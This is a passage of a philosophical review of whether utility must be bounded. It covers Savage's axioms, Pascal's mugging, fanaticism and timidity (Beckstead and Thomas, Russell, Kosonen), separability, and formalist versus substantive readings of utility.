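A formalist can therefore accept Savage's result and argue that anyone who insists on unbounded utility is reasoning backwards. If no preferences that satisfy the axioms yield an unbounded function, then such a function doesn't describe an ideal agent. We could still use one if we didn't expect it to rank infinite gambles, because the paradoxes come from wanting an unbounded function to rank all of them.

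The result is much harder to accept if utility measures how good outcomes are. Suppose that each person rescued from death adds as much good as the last, and that there is no limit to how many people could be rescued. Goodness then has no ceiling, and neither does a utility function that measures it. To keep Savage's axioms, a believer in the substantive reading would have to say that the good of rescuing one more person eventually shrinks almost to nothing. It would be odd to learn this from a puzzle about infinite gambles, which doesn't seem to tell us anything about the people being rescued. (Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem because it assumes a fixed group of people, so if each person's utility is bounded, the sum is too.)

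One could instead reject Bernoulli's hypothesis and allow value to differ from utility. On Dietrich's measure, for example, a person's welfare can rise indefinitely even though her utility has an upper limit. But Savage's axioms also require a lower limit, and Dietrich's method doesn't work when utility has both, so we would need another way to measure value.

### Methuselah's preferences

Many people think that bounded utility misdescribes what they want, or what it is reasonable to want. Vann McGee, whom Russell and Isaacs quote, imagines a thousand years of utter happiness that begin in the far future. If utility is bounded, some starting date must be so distant that we should give up those thousand years for a Snickers bar today. Otherwise each successive thousand years would add at least as much utility as the bar, and the total would eventually exceed any upper limit. McGee finds it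 hard to believe that reason demands this trade.

McGee's argument assumes that the chocolate bar adds the same utility whatever happens in the future. An example from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne doesn't need that assumption. Methuselah says he would give up a certain dollar for any nonzero chance of extra years of life, however small, if the number of years were large enough. If a dollar adds one unit of utility, then some lifespan must add more than a million units for him to prefer a one-in-a-million chance of it to the dollar. Another must add more than a billion, and so on without limit.

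This is also a problem for formalists, because Methuselah is describing his preferences between gambles, not a feeling about how good long lives are. Each gamble has only two outcomes, and his preferences between finite gambles can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. They become inconsistent only when he has to rank a gamble like G. A formalist who accepts Savage's axioms must call Methuselah's preferences irrational because he can't extend them consistently to infinite gambles, even if he never faces one.

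Russell and Isaacs are wary of treating our ordinary reluctance to pay much for tiny chances of enormous prizes as evidence that Methuselah is unusual. They distrust such reactions to large numbers, and cite an experiment in which people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000. They find Methuselah's preferences reasonable but also think the arguments against them are strong, and admit they are not sure what to think.

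### Leaving out the troublesome gambles

The simplest way to keep unbounded utility is to deny that an agent has to rank gambles like G. In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) attributes this policy to von Neumann and Morgenstern and to Jeffrey, who set no upper limit on utility in general but require the prizes within any single gamble to have one.

An agent with unbounded utility can still rank some gambles with infinitely many prizes. If the utilities of the prizes are 1, 2, 3 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected utility is only 2. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) gives axioms that allow gambles of this kind without forcing utility to be bounded, provided that every gamble the agent ranks has a finite expected utility. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models* (Wakker 1993) does something similar for Savage's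 theory, using a condition called truncation-continuity. Roughly, this means that if a gamble is better than some alternative, it remains better when its prizes are capped at a high enough level. Statisticians can then use the bell curve, which has no highest or lowest value, with an unbounded utility function.

The drawback is that an agent can't use the theory to evaluate the gambles it leaves out. People sometimes defend leaving them out on the grounds that nobody could cover all of G's prizes, but the forum post *Utility need not be bounded* notes, in the discussion below it, that the same is true of the gamble on 1, 2, 3 and so on. An offer can also cause trouble even if the agent doubts that it is genuine. If she thinks there is one chance in a billion that pressing a button will let her play G, pressing it has infinite expected utility. The theory then can't rank pressing the button,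 and if everything she might do carries some such chance, it can't rank any of her options.

### Weakening the axioms

The post proposes changing Savage's axioms instead. It starts with acts that have finitely many outcomes and adds acts with infinitely many outcomes as limits of these. Utility can then be unbounded, and G has infinite utility. But all options with infinite positive utility tie, so the agent is indifferent between G and a version in which every prize is one unit better, which violates the sure-thing principle. The proposal also leaves some gambles unranked, such as a version of G in which every second prize is a loss.

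One could keep the sure-thing principle and drop only P7. A commenter on the forum post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* at first called P7 self-evident, then had doubts after considering two St. Petersburg tickets, one costing $1 and the other $2. Each ticket is better than any prize the other could pay, so P7 implies that they are equally good, but the cheaper one is obviously better. Comparing the tickets state by state and averaging the differences gives the right answer here. The cheaper ticket leaves its owner a dollar richer however the coin lands, so the average difference is a dollar. The philosopher Mark Colyvan built a theory on this idea, and *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* defends an amended version. But if the tickets depend on separate coins, as A and B did, the average difference is undefined.

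Goodsell develops a more general theory, whose axioms keep as much of the standard theory as unbounded utility allows, and proves that the axioms are consistent, so unbounded utility need not lead to contradiction. The theory still allows the agent to pay to draw again, as does any theory that ranks the gamble G above each of its prizes.

### Values beyond the real numbers

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that bounded utility makes us change our values "even in finite cases" to solve a problem about infinite ones. He would rather use the hyperreal numbers, which include the ordinary numbers along with infinite and infinitely small ones. To evaluate an endless sum such as 1 + 1 + 1 + …, he treats the sequence of its running totals (1, 2, 3 and so on) as a single infinite number, ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + … is then 2ω, exactly twice as large. Adding up G's expected utility toss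 by toss gives the first sum, and doubling the utility of every prize gives the second, so the better gamble gets the higher number.

This method gives some sums no definite value. Consider a gamble that yields utilities of 2, −8, 24, −64 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. Its expected utility is 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, and the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. The sum is infinitely large and positive if we choose to count the odd positions in this sequence of totals, and infinitely large and negative if we choose the even ones. Ord prefers to say that it is indeterminate whether such a sum is above zero, which leaves it unsettled whether the agent should accept the gamble.

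Continuity also fails. If G is worth ω, a gamble that gives any ordinary chance of G above zero, and nothing otherwise, is worth infinitely more than a day at the seaside, so no ordinary probability of G makes the two equally good. Since ω is larger than every finite number, the agent will still pay to draw again.

Russell and Isaacs also use infinite values, but they keep the Countable Sure Thing Principle. In their example, a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better for a girl named Maggie than a trip to the park. She always chooses the option with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences violate continuity, so no ordinary utility function represents them, but unlike Lin's, they don't lead to foreseeable losses. Russell (2020) proved in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* that preferences satisfying the countable version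 of independence can always be represented in a similar way. Each outcome gets a possibly infinite sequence of numbers, and the agent compares options by the expected value of the first number, using later numbers only to break ties.

So an agent can avoid paying to draw again without having an ordinary bounded utility function, but the numbers in each place of the sequence must still be bounded. If no finite lifespan is infinitely better to Methuselah than a dollar, the differences he cares about must still all fall below some upper limit.

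## Tiny chances of enormous outcomes under each reading

The arguments for an upper limit on utility use gambles with infinitely many prizes, but a limit also matters for a gamble with only two outcomes if one is extremely good and extremely unlikely. The best-known example is Pascal's mugging, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2009 after informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In the version that Kosonen (2022) discusses in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, a stranger claims to be an Operator from the Seventh Dimension and promises to use magic to help quadrillions of orphans there if Pascal gives him ten livres.

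Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying. But if his utility keeps rising with the number of orphans helped, even a very small chance that the offer is genuine can give paying the higher expected utility. The mugger can then ask for more money and promise to help more orphans. Pascal could resist by becoming more doubtful as the promises grow. If he thinks a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. That is a sensible way to treat a suspicious stranger, but it doesn't help with gambles with stated odds, such as a draw from an enormous urn.

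Such gambles raise the question of fanaticism, which Russell (2021) defines in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* as the principle that for any finite good and any probability above zero, some larger finite good at that probability is better than the first good for certain. There is a matching principle for losses. Mild versions of such trade-offs are familiar. In Russell's example, a woman with a slight cough misses her mother's birthday because of the small chance that she would give her grandfather COVID-19. Russell also cites a much more extreme claim by Bostrom, which implies that a reduction of one in a million million million million in the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy humanity or ruin its prospects would be better than saving 100,000 lives directly.

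### Two agents who save lives

Two agents maximise expected utility and care only about how many people they save, always preferring to save more. The first agent's utility is n, the number of people saved. The second agent's utility is n/(n + 1,000,000), which is ½ for a million people and approaches 1 without reaching it.

| Choice | First agent gambles if | Second agent gambles if |
|---|---|---|
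| 1,000 lives for certain, or a one-in-a-million chance of N | N is over 1 billion | Never |
| One life for certain, or a one-in-a-million chance of N | N is over 1 million | N is over 1 trillion |
| 1 billion lives for certain, or a 99.9% chance of N | N is over about 1.001 billion | Never |

The second agent's utility for 1,000 lives is about 0.001. A one-in-a-million chance of saving any number of people is worth less than 0.000001 to her, so she refuses the gamble in the first row. However, she does give tiny chances some weight, since she will give up one certain life for such a chance at a large enough prize. Kosonen points out that an agent with bounded utility would still pay the mugger something.

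The last row shows a drawback of the ceiling on her utility. Saving a billion lives has a utility of 0.999001, while a 99.9 per cent chance of saving any number has an expected utility below 0.999. She would therefore choose to save a billion people for certain over a 99.9 per cent chance of saving everyone in a thousand galaxies.

We could raise the number at which this happens by replacing the million in her formula with a million billion. But she would then give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving only slightly more than a billion, much like the first agent. A commenter on the forum post *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues that a bound low enough to affect practical decisions looks like a failure to take large numbers seriously, while an astronomically high one makes no practical difference. The post itself defends bounded utility partly by introspection, because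 the improvements seem to approach an optimum when one imagines better and better utopias. That may be good evidence about one person's desires, but it doesn't show where the optimum lies.

### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that the second agent's problem isn't peculiar to her formula. In their story, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then keeps offering new trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent. The person accepts 50,000 of them and dies that night, because the final ticket had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving its 10^50,000 years.

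If the devil offers lives saved instead of years, starting with one life, our first agent makes every trade. The second accepts nine trades, which give her a 99.1 per cent chance of saving a billion people, and refuses the tenth. If each trade reduced the probability by only one part in a million, she would stop once she had a chance of saving a trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas generalise this into a trilemma. They call a theory *timid* if, for every drop in probability, however small, there is some payoff for which no larger payoff would compensate for the drop. They call it *reckless* if it accepts what Russell calls fanaticism. If a theory isn't timid, we can start with any certain payoff and repeatedly exchange it for a larger payoff at a slightly lower probability, improving the gamble each time. A finite number of exchanges reduces the probability to one in a million, or to any other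 level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff, so the theory is reckless. Every theory is therefore timid, reckless or non-transitive.

This argument doesn't assume expected utility theory. Bob, who squares probabilities and values every life equally, treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a million million. He will give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance only if it could save more than a million billion, but he is still reckless. One could instead ignore probabilities below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas give a careful version of this policy, in which very unlikely extremes only break ties. Their version implies that saving 10⁸⁰ people with a probability just below the threshold is no better than saving one person with a probability just above it. Ignoring small probabilities also violates independence.

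Beckstead and Thomas also use a raffle to argue against timidity. Suppose a theory says that a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people is no worse than a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any larger number. A raffle ticket has a 10 per cent chance of winning, and a win starts a machine that saves the 1,000. We now improve the machine so that it saves 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. After a second improvement, it usually saves 100,000 but saves 998 when it malfunctions. After a thousand improvements, a malfunction saves nobody, and we have a 9.9 per cent chance of saving a vast number. Anyone who defends the theory's original judgment must say that at least one of these steps wasn't an improvement.

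Recklessness has other problems besides the trouble with infinite gambles. If, for any certain good we name, some finite payoff at a given probability is better, then an infinite payoff at that probability is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants could either build a utopia or use their resources to look for a way to achieve something infinitely good. The descendants are nearly certain that no such way exists, but if they are reckless, they will keep looking as long as they are not completely certain.

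### Limited value or caution about risk

The second agent's refusals have two possible explanations. She may average value over the possibilities, with each further life adding less value and the total never exceeding some limit. Or every life may add as much value as the last, but she is so cautious about risking value that her utility has a limit even though value doesn't. Russell distinguishes these as two ways to reject fanaticism, one by denying that anything is valuable enough to justify such gambles, and the other by denying that we should weigh risks in proportion to value.

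On the substantive reading, explaining the agent's choices by a limit on value is open to the earlier objection that each rescue does the same for the person rescued. If the explanation is instead that the agent is merely cautious, we can ask why a 0.1 per cent risk should count for more than any amount of extra good.

Russell adds that the two ideas can be hard to separate, because doing so requires a scale of value that doesn't come from how we trade off risks. Only some theories provide such a scale. Beckstead and Thomas similarly observe that explaining timidity by a limit on value requires facts about how *much* better one outcome is than another.

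A strict formalist can't state the distinction. She has only the agent's ranking of outcomes, on which more lives are always better, and the agent's ranking of gambles, and both are the same under either explanation. Under both explanations, "value has a limit" is false of the second agent if it means that some outcome is the best possible, and true if it means that the utility function we average is bounded.

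A formalist might reply that the two explanations imply different choices when something besides lives is at stake, such as paintings in a burning museum. If each additional life adds less value than the last, the agent will sacrifice fewer paintings for each one, even when no risk is involved, whereas an agent who is only cautious about risk may keep exchanging them at the same rate. The formalist can record this difference as one between two larger sets of preferences, but she can't treat it as evidence about how valuable the lives are. She can still accept or reject fanaticism, which concerns only the ranking of gambles, and Russell notes that we can evaluate it without first separating diminishing value from caution.

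Someone who believes in independent value may be unsure whether it has a limit, and Beckstead and Thomas argue that even a little doubt is dangerous. Suppose an agent applies expected utility theory to moral uncertainty and accepts that one option is better than another if it is at least as good on every theory she takes seriously and better on at least one. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that her utility is a weighted sum of the utilities those theories assign. If we add a trillionth of our first agent's utility to the second's, the sum has no upper limit, and she will give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of about a million billion lives. Beckstead and Thomas allow that this may be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently, for example by following whichever theory seems most likely.

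### Lives in a distant galaxy

Beckstead and Thomas also argue that a timid agent's decisions depend on distant events that she can't affect. Suppose only the number of happy lives matters, wherever they are. P and Q are gambles that affect only our own galaxy. D is what happens in a distant galaxy. We can't influence D, but it happens to depend on the same draw as P and Q.

| Happy lives | 99.9% chance | 0.1% chance |
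|---|---|---|
| P, nearby | 1 trillion | 0 |
| Q, nearby | 0 | 1 billion |
| D, far away | 1 billion | 0 |
| P with D | 1.001 trillion | 0 |
| Q with D | 1 billion | 1 billion |

P is clearly better than Q, since it offers a thousand times as many lives with a far higher probability. It seems natural that adding the same distant events to both can't reverse their order. This principle, called separability, implies that P with D is better than Q with D. But Q with D is a billion lives for certain, and P with D is a 99.9 per cent chance of about a trillion. The second agent prefers the billion, so she violates separability. We can construct a similar case against any timid theory, and the devil's trades lead any theory that isn't timid to fanaticism.

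The ceiling on the second agent's utility also makes her favor some strange long shots. If a trillion happy lives already exist, one more adds about 10⁻¹⁸ to her utility, compared with about 10⁻⁶ if there are none. Suppose she thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the trillion lives don't exist. She would then choose an option that adds one life only if they don't exist over an option that adds a hundred only if they do. Beckstead and Thomas make the same point with a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory about a terrible past.

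Russell replies that separability can't be true in general if only the number of lives matters. His proof uses three lotteries. W is a St. Petersburg game whose prizes, in happy lives, are 2, 4, 8 and so on. X and Y also depend on a separate bonus coin. If the bonus coin lands heads, X gives one life and Y gives one fewer than twice W's prize. If it lands tails, the prizes for X and Y are swapped.

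| | Bonus heads, 1 toss | Bonus heads, 2 tosses | Bonus heads, 3 tosses | Bonus tails, 1 toss | Bonus tails, 2 tosses | Bonus tails, 3 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X gives one life with a probability of ½, three with ¼, seven with ⅛, and so on. Each number is one less than W gives with the same probability, so W is better than X, and it is better than Y for the same reason. If W occurs both nearby and in the distant galaxy, with the same result in each, then by separability, replacing the nearby W with X makes things worse, and replacing the distant W with Y makes them worse again. But X and Y together give as many lives as the two copies of W, however the coins land. Separability therefore leads to a contradiction, unless we deny that W is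 better than X.

Separability restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports the argument for fanaticism. But Russell doubts that we have a reason to accept the restricted principle, because the idea that distant events are irrelevant supports the unrestricted principle just as well.

An agent could also keep separability and deny that only the total number of lives matters. For example, she could apply the second agent's formula to each galaxy and add the results. Her utility would have an upper limit, so she would reject fanaticism, and distant lives would never affect her choices here. But a billion people would have a utility of about 1 in one galaxy and about 2 if divided equally between two galaxies. That is hard to believe as a claim about how good their lives are. A formalist can accept it as a consistent set of preferences, though she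 can't cite the independent value of nearby lives as a reason for separability.

Russell also examines an argument for fanaticism by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. Wilkinson argues that if fanaticism is false, a risky option can be no better than a safe one when considered alone, but better once we account for our uncertainty about how many people flourished in the ancient Indus Valley. If research removed that uncertainty, we would judge the risky option no better, whatever we discovered. Wilkinson finds this absurd, since we could foresee that judgment without doing the research. Russell answers that the principle behind this complaint also rules out fanaticism, because fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than every one of their possible results. He finds neither argument for fanaticism persuasive, but he doesn't conclude that it is false.

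### Gambles that everyone would want

The forum post *On expected utility, part 2* defends long shots by considering the people whose lives are at stake. Suppose a thousand people are drowning, and we can either save one of them, chosen at random, or take a 1 per cent chance of saving them all. Each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of survival under the first option and a 1 per cent chance under the second, so they would all want us to gamble.

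The same reasoning counts much more strongly against the second agent. Suppose a trillion people are in danger. She can save a billion of them, chosen at random, or take a 99.9 per cent chance of saving everyone. She chooses the billion, as she did in the last row of the table. This reduces each person's chance of survival from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

Kosonen shows that anyone who ranks outcomes by total well-being and maximises the expectation of a bounded function of that total must violate Harsanyi's Pareto condition for gambles. In her simplest case, one person, Alice, is offered a slightly favourable gamble with her own well-being. The gamble is better for Alice and affects nobody else. But where the curve relating total well-being to utility flattens, a small loss can reduce utility by more than a slightly larger gain increases it, and the agent then ranks the gamble below the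 safe option. Kosonen finds violations even if caution about well-being is already part of what makes a gamble good for Alice.

Kosonen's result is consistent with Harsanyi's theorem, since anyone who rejects the theorem's conclusion must reject at least one of its premises. She doesn't take the result to show that utility should be unbounded. She argues that ignoring small probabilities also violates the Pareto condition, so the condition doesn't favour either way of avoiding fanaticism over the other.

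If the second agent's utility is supposed to measure how good outcomes are, the trillion people have a strong complaint, because she calls an option better overall that is worse for each of them. If it only represents her preferences, she has not been inconsistent. A formalist can still call her unkind, or add the Pareto condition as a moral requirement, but that condition is not among the axioms of expected utility theory.

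### Whether utility must be proportional to numbers

Many discussions of Pascal's mugging assume that helping n people has n times the utility of helping one, however many other people there are. We stipulated that this assumption, sometimes called the linear utility hypothesis, is true of our first agent. The representation theorem gives no reason to think it is true of anyone else, because the theorem does not restrict how quickly utility rises with the number of people helped.

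Critics of the hypothesis say that it doesn't fit what people want even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose humanity can either become a civilisation of 10¹⁰⁰ people with long and happy lives, or take a 10 per cent chance of 10¹⁰² such people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Under the hypothesis the gamble is ten times as good, yet hardly anyone would take it. Counting extinction as an additional evil, beyond the missing lives, doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough population would outweigh the penalty, however large we made it, and the gamble would look no wiser.

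A better defence of the hypothesis is that it is approximately true of small changes. If the universe contains a vast number of people and we can help only a few, we affect such a short stretch of the utility curve that it is practically straight. This is a good reason to pay ten times as much to help ten times as many people in ordinary cases. The reasoning doesn't apply to the mugger, who claims that Pascal's decision would affect a very large share of all the people who exist.

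Even if the critics are right, utility may have no upper limit. Suppose a third agent's utility is the logarithm of the number of lives. She turns down the gamble with humanity's future, because a utility of 100 is more than a tenth of 102. But she is still a fanatic. She will give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving more people, if the number saved has more than three million digits.

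For a formalist, if Pascal satisfies the axioms and there is some small probability at which no promise, however large, would persuade him to give up his ten livres, then his utility has an upper limit almost by definition. Refusing one particular offer does not imply a limit. On the substantive reading, even refusing every offer may show only that he is cautious, and the orphans may still matter as much as the linear utility hypothesis implies.

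### Living forever

Yudkowsky's forum post *The Lifespan Dilemma*, based on an argument by Wei Dai, adapts the devil's trades to agents like the third one. Someone has an 80 per cent chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. For a penny, they can raise the number of years to 10^(10^(10^10)), but their chance of living that long falls to 99.9999 per cent of what it was. Even if their utility is only the logarithm of the years they live, they gain by accepting, because that logarithm rises from ten billion to 10^(10^10). If they accept every similar offer that follows, they end up with one chance in 10^1000 of an inconceivably long life. To avoid this, they have to refuse some particular offer along the way. Yudkowsky writes that the dilemma confuses him.

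Elsewhere, in a passage quoted in *VNM expected utility theory*, he compares two other gambles. The first is an 80 per cent chance of living forever and a 0.0001 per cent chance of living for a googolplex (10^(10^100)) years. The second is an 80.0001 per cent chance of living for N years. He says no finite N would make him choose the second.

The post suggests that he may rank immortality above all finite lifespans in the way the mathematician Melvin Hausner described in 1952. Hausner's theory, called lexicographic utility, drops the continuity axiom and gives the agent a list of utility functions. The agent uses the later functions only to break ties, as Maggie does when choosing between the aquarium and the park. If the first function records only whether the agent lives forever, she compares an 80 per cent chance of immortality with no chance, whatever the value of N.

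An ordinary bounded utility function also fits Yudkowsky's preference, so such a drastic change isn't required. The function has to make living forever somewhat better than the limit that the utility of finite lifespans approaches. If immortality has a utility of 1 and every finite lifespan has less than 0.999, the option with N years is worth less than 0.7993, and the other option is worth at least 0.8.

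Lexicographic utility also doesn't solve the Lifespan Dilemma, in which every lifespan is finite, so all the options tie on the first function. The agent will refuse some wonderful offer if the second function has an upper limit, and will end up almost certain to die within the hour if it doesn't. If immortality is possible, she will sacrifice any finite lifespan for the slightest increase in her chance of it. She would also rarely reach the second function, because most decisions might slightly affect that chance. The post recommends that she keep thinking until she can tell which option is better by the first function, or runs out of time.

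The post favours applying the usual axioms only to *strong* preferences, as it did for the parent with one car. Which preferences count as strong depends on the context. Someone may prefer green socks to red ones in a context that includes only socks and ice cream. In a context that includes immortality, she may not care enough about the colour to accept any measurable risk for it. Her utility function for that context then treats the socks as equal, but this doesn't imply that she has no preference between them. The post calls this the contextual-strength interpretation, and suggests that preferences between finite lifespans may be too weak to count when living forever is at stake.

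This is a natural way to describe people who don't want to trade a chance of immortality for socks, but its verdict depends heavily on the choice of context. If the context includes quadrillions of orphans, Pascal's attachment to ten livres may be too weak to count, which would favour paying the mugger. If the context excludes the orphans, he can keep his money. The interpretation doesn't determine which context is right when someone makes an incredible promise, and choosing the one without the orphans would amount to ignoring a small probability.

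### Which gambles each reading settles

The first two agents both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so a formalist can't fault either of them for any single choice between saving lives and gambling. But the axioms do link each agent's choices to one another. If an agent would never give up 1,000 certain lives for a one-in-a-million chance of more, then no number of lives can have more than a million times the utility of 1,000 (taking saving nobody as zero). Her utility therefore has an upper limit, so for any drop in probability, however slight, there is some number of lives she won't put at that much extra risk, no matter how many more she could save.

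So a formalist can tell an agent that she may not both refuse the gamble on 1,000 lives however large the prize and accept all of the devil's trades. The agent decides which to give up. If the formalist also accepts Savage's axioms, utility must have a limit and the agent must refuse some of the trades, but she can still decide how many to accept before she refuses.

The substantive reading has stronger implications if we add that each life saved does as much good as the last and that we should maximise expected good, as Bernoulli's hypothesis implies. Anyone who accepts both claims must choose a one-in-a-million chance of saving slightly more than a billion people over saving 1,000 for certain, even if she would rather refuse. If she accepts the first claim but rejects the second, the value of the lives no longer determines her choice, and she has to decide how much risk to accept. If she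 accepts the second but would refuse the gamble however many people it might save, she must say that rescuing people does less and less good as their number grows, which could be false whatever she prefers.

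## What utility can tell an agent to want

An agent who refuses a tiny chance of saving billions of people and an agent who accepts it can both satisfy the axioms, so the axioms don't determine which of them is right. Whether decision theory offers any further guidance depends on which of Buchak's two versions of the rule we adopt. The first requires an agent to maximise the expectation of the utilities it has. The second requires only that some utility function fit the agent's preferences, which amounts to satisfying the axioms.

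If the woman who refused her doctor's treatment wants the extra years as much as she says, she follows the second instruction but not the first. To follow the first, she would have to accept a 60 per cent chance of success or, if reasoning can change desires, come to want the later years less.

A formalist can't tell an agent to maximise the utilities she already has, because that instruction makes sense only if someone can have a utility function and fail to maximise its expectation. For a formalist, an agent who satisfies the axioms already maximises her expected utility, and an agent who violates them has no utilities. Someone who makes Allais's choices, which violate the axioms, therefore can't follow the advice to maximise her expected utility, though she can follow the advice to change one of her choices. Okasha's case for using the economists' reading in a theory of how people ought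 to choose likewise rests on what the axioms can justify. A functionalist can tell an agent both to maximise her expected utility and to change one of her choices, provided her preferences are close enough to consistent to show what she wants.

### Any consistent aim will do

Buchak compares the axioms with logic. A man who believes that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds, and concludes that penguins can fly, has consistent beliefs, whether or not the evidence supports them. Similarly, the axioms test whether preferences are consistent with each other, not whether they are reasonable. People often call decision theory "Humean", after the philosopher David Hume, who held that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. The axioms permit this preference too, as long as the agent's choices among gambles are consistent with it.

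This seems to give an agent very little guidance. *Rationality in Economics* argues that rationality in normative decision theory has become "little more than a structural consistency criterion" and needs to be supplemented with criteria that reflect reality.

Utility theory offers even less advice to someone who has not yet formed a preference. The man choosing between two unfamiliar careers wants to know which to prefer. Completeness requires him to rank them, but either ranking may be consistent with his other preferences. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* objects that formal theories leave out reasons. It proposes that a person's preferences depend on the reasons that motivate him and on how he weighs different combinations of them. If the man knows how he weighs independence against being useful, he may be able to work out which career he prefers. But he has to supply the weighing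 himself, and it could be a bad one.

The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) adds a modest restriction in *Morals by agreement*, where utility measures only *considered* preferences. These rest on adequate experience and reflection, and involve attitudes as well as behaviour. This would presumably disqualify a preference for the army that came from a recruiting poster. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Bermúdez thinks views of this kind lead to a regress. If the man says he prefers the army but keeps choosing the church, he has to decide which preference to endorse, and for that he first needs a considered preference about which one to endorse.

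### A sandwich, a whale and a sunny day

The usual reply to the charge of emptiness is that a consistent agent's preferences constrain one another. In an example from *Pinpointing Utility*, someone is indifferent between a tasty sandwich tomorrow and a 1/500 chance of being a whale for the day, and also between the sandwich and a 30 per cent chance of sun instead of the usual rain. If a normal day has a utility of 0 and a day with the sandwich has a utility of 1, a day as a whale has 500 and a sunny day has 1/0.3, or 3⅓. Since 3⅓ is 1/150 of 500, she should be indifferent between certain sun and a 1/150 chance of being a whale, even if she has never compared them.

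Suppose she does compare them, and finds that she would rather have a sunny day than a 1/100 chance of being a whale. If she keeps this preference, a sunny day has a utility of more than 5, and a 30 per cent chance of one is worth more than one and a half sandwiches. So she must give up either the new answer or at least one of her earlier ones, and the axioms don't determine which.

The agent's utilities also don't determine how the values of separate goods add up. If she values one sandwich as much as a 1/500 chance of being a whale, she may not value two as much as a 1/250 chance, because she may not be hungry after the first. Each utility belongs to a whole outcome, so to assign utilities to the parts, she must also judge that the parts matter independently.

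The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more everyday example. Carlsmith (2022), in *On expected utility*, imagines someone who wants to go for a walk but has heard in the pub that deer may come and trample her garden. If she stays at home, she can chase them away. She would give up ten walks to save the garden from certain destruction, and each walk adds the same value to her life. We can then give the outcomes these utilities:

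| | Deer come | Deer don't come |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 | 1 |
| Stay at home | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If p is the chance that the deer come, the walk has an expected utility of 1 − p, so she should go if p is below 10 per cent. She has to go or stay even if nobody can estimate p from gossip in a pub, and if she goes, she is treating the chance as no more than 10 per cent.

When she is unsure about the value of the garden as well, we learn much less from one choice. Staying at home makes sense if the chance of deer is 1 per cent and the garden is worth 150 walks, and also if the chance is 10 per cent and the garden is worth 15. We could tell these two cases apart by asking whether she would rather win a million dollars if the deer come or if she draws the one marked ball from an urn of twenty. She should bet on the urn if she thinks the chance of deer is 1 per cent, and on the deer if she thinks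 it is 10 per cent.

So consistency gives a good deal of guidance to someone who already has many firm preferences, but very little to someone who has few. Carlsmith accepts that when a person's answers conflict, she must revise them but the theory doesn't determine how, and in the end "you just have to decide". He adds that choosing a coin toss for a larger prize over a smaller prize for certain *is* deciding that the larger prize is worth at least twice as much. But if desirability is independent of her choices, she could make that choice and be wrong about what the prizes are worth.

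### Choosing by expected goodness

Wedgwood thinks an agent should be guided by how good her options are, not by her preferences. He argues for this by asking what a preference could be if a rational agent's preferences have to satisfy the axioms.

Preferences can be understood as *likings*, which conflict even in sensible people. Someone may like John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* for being illuminating but dislike its hundreds of pages of earnest prose. Neither feeling is a judgment about whether to read the book.

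Preferences could be *choices*, but what a rational person chooses can depend on what else is available. Suppose a career in the army and a career in the church are so different that neither is better, yet they aren't equally good. Both are reasonable choices. If we add an army career with $500 more in salary, the original army career is no longer a reasonable choice, but the church still is. If preferences are choices, the church is then preferred to the original army career when there are three options but not when there are two, and no fixed set of utilities can represent that.

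They could also be *beliefs about which option is better*, but an agent can believe that A is probably better when she should choose B. Suppose she thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that A is better than B by one unit, and a 49 per cent chance that B is better than A by a hundred. She should choose B, because its expected advantage is 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1 = 48.49 units.

On this view, she should compare the expected goodness of the two options. If we call that comparison a preference, her preferences will satisfy the coherence axioms, such as transitivity and independence. But her beliefs about goodness now fully explain her choice, and Wedgwood concludes that we no longer need preference or utility to explain rational choice.

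On this view, the man with two careers can try to find out which is better before he has a preference, and he can be wrong. Bermúdez objects that goodness can't guide anyone, because people have access to it only through their beliefs, but Wedgwood's agent needs only those beliefs. Bermúdez also thinks that a subjective notion of goodness would bring back the problems of a preference-based theory. But beliefs about goodness, unlike bare preferences, can be false or badly supported by evidence, so at least one of those problems seems not to return. Buchak, who reviewed Bermúdez's book, suggests that we may also judge a choice by facts the agent couldn't use. We could then say that the man chose the worse career but chose sensibly, given what he knew.

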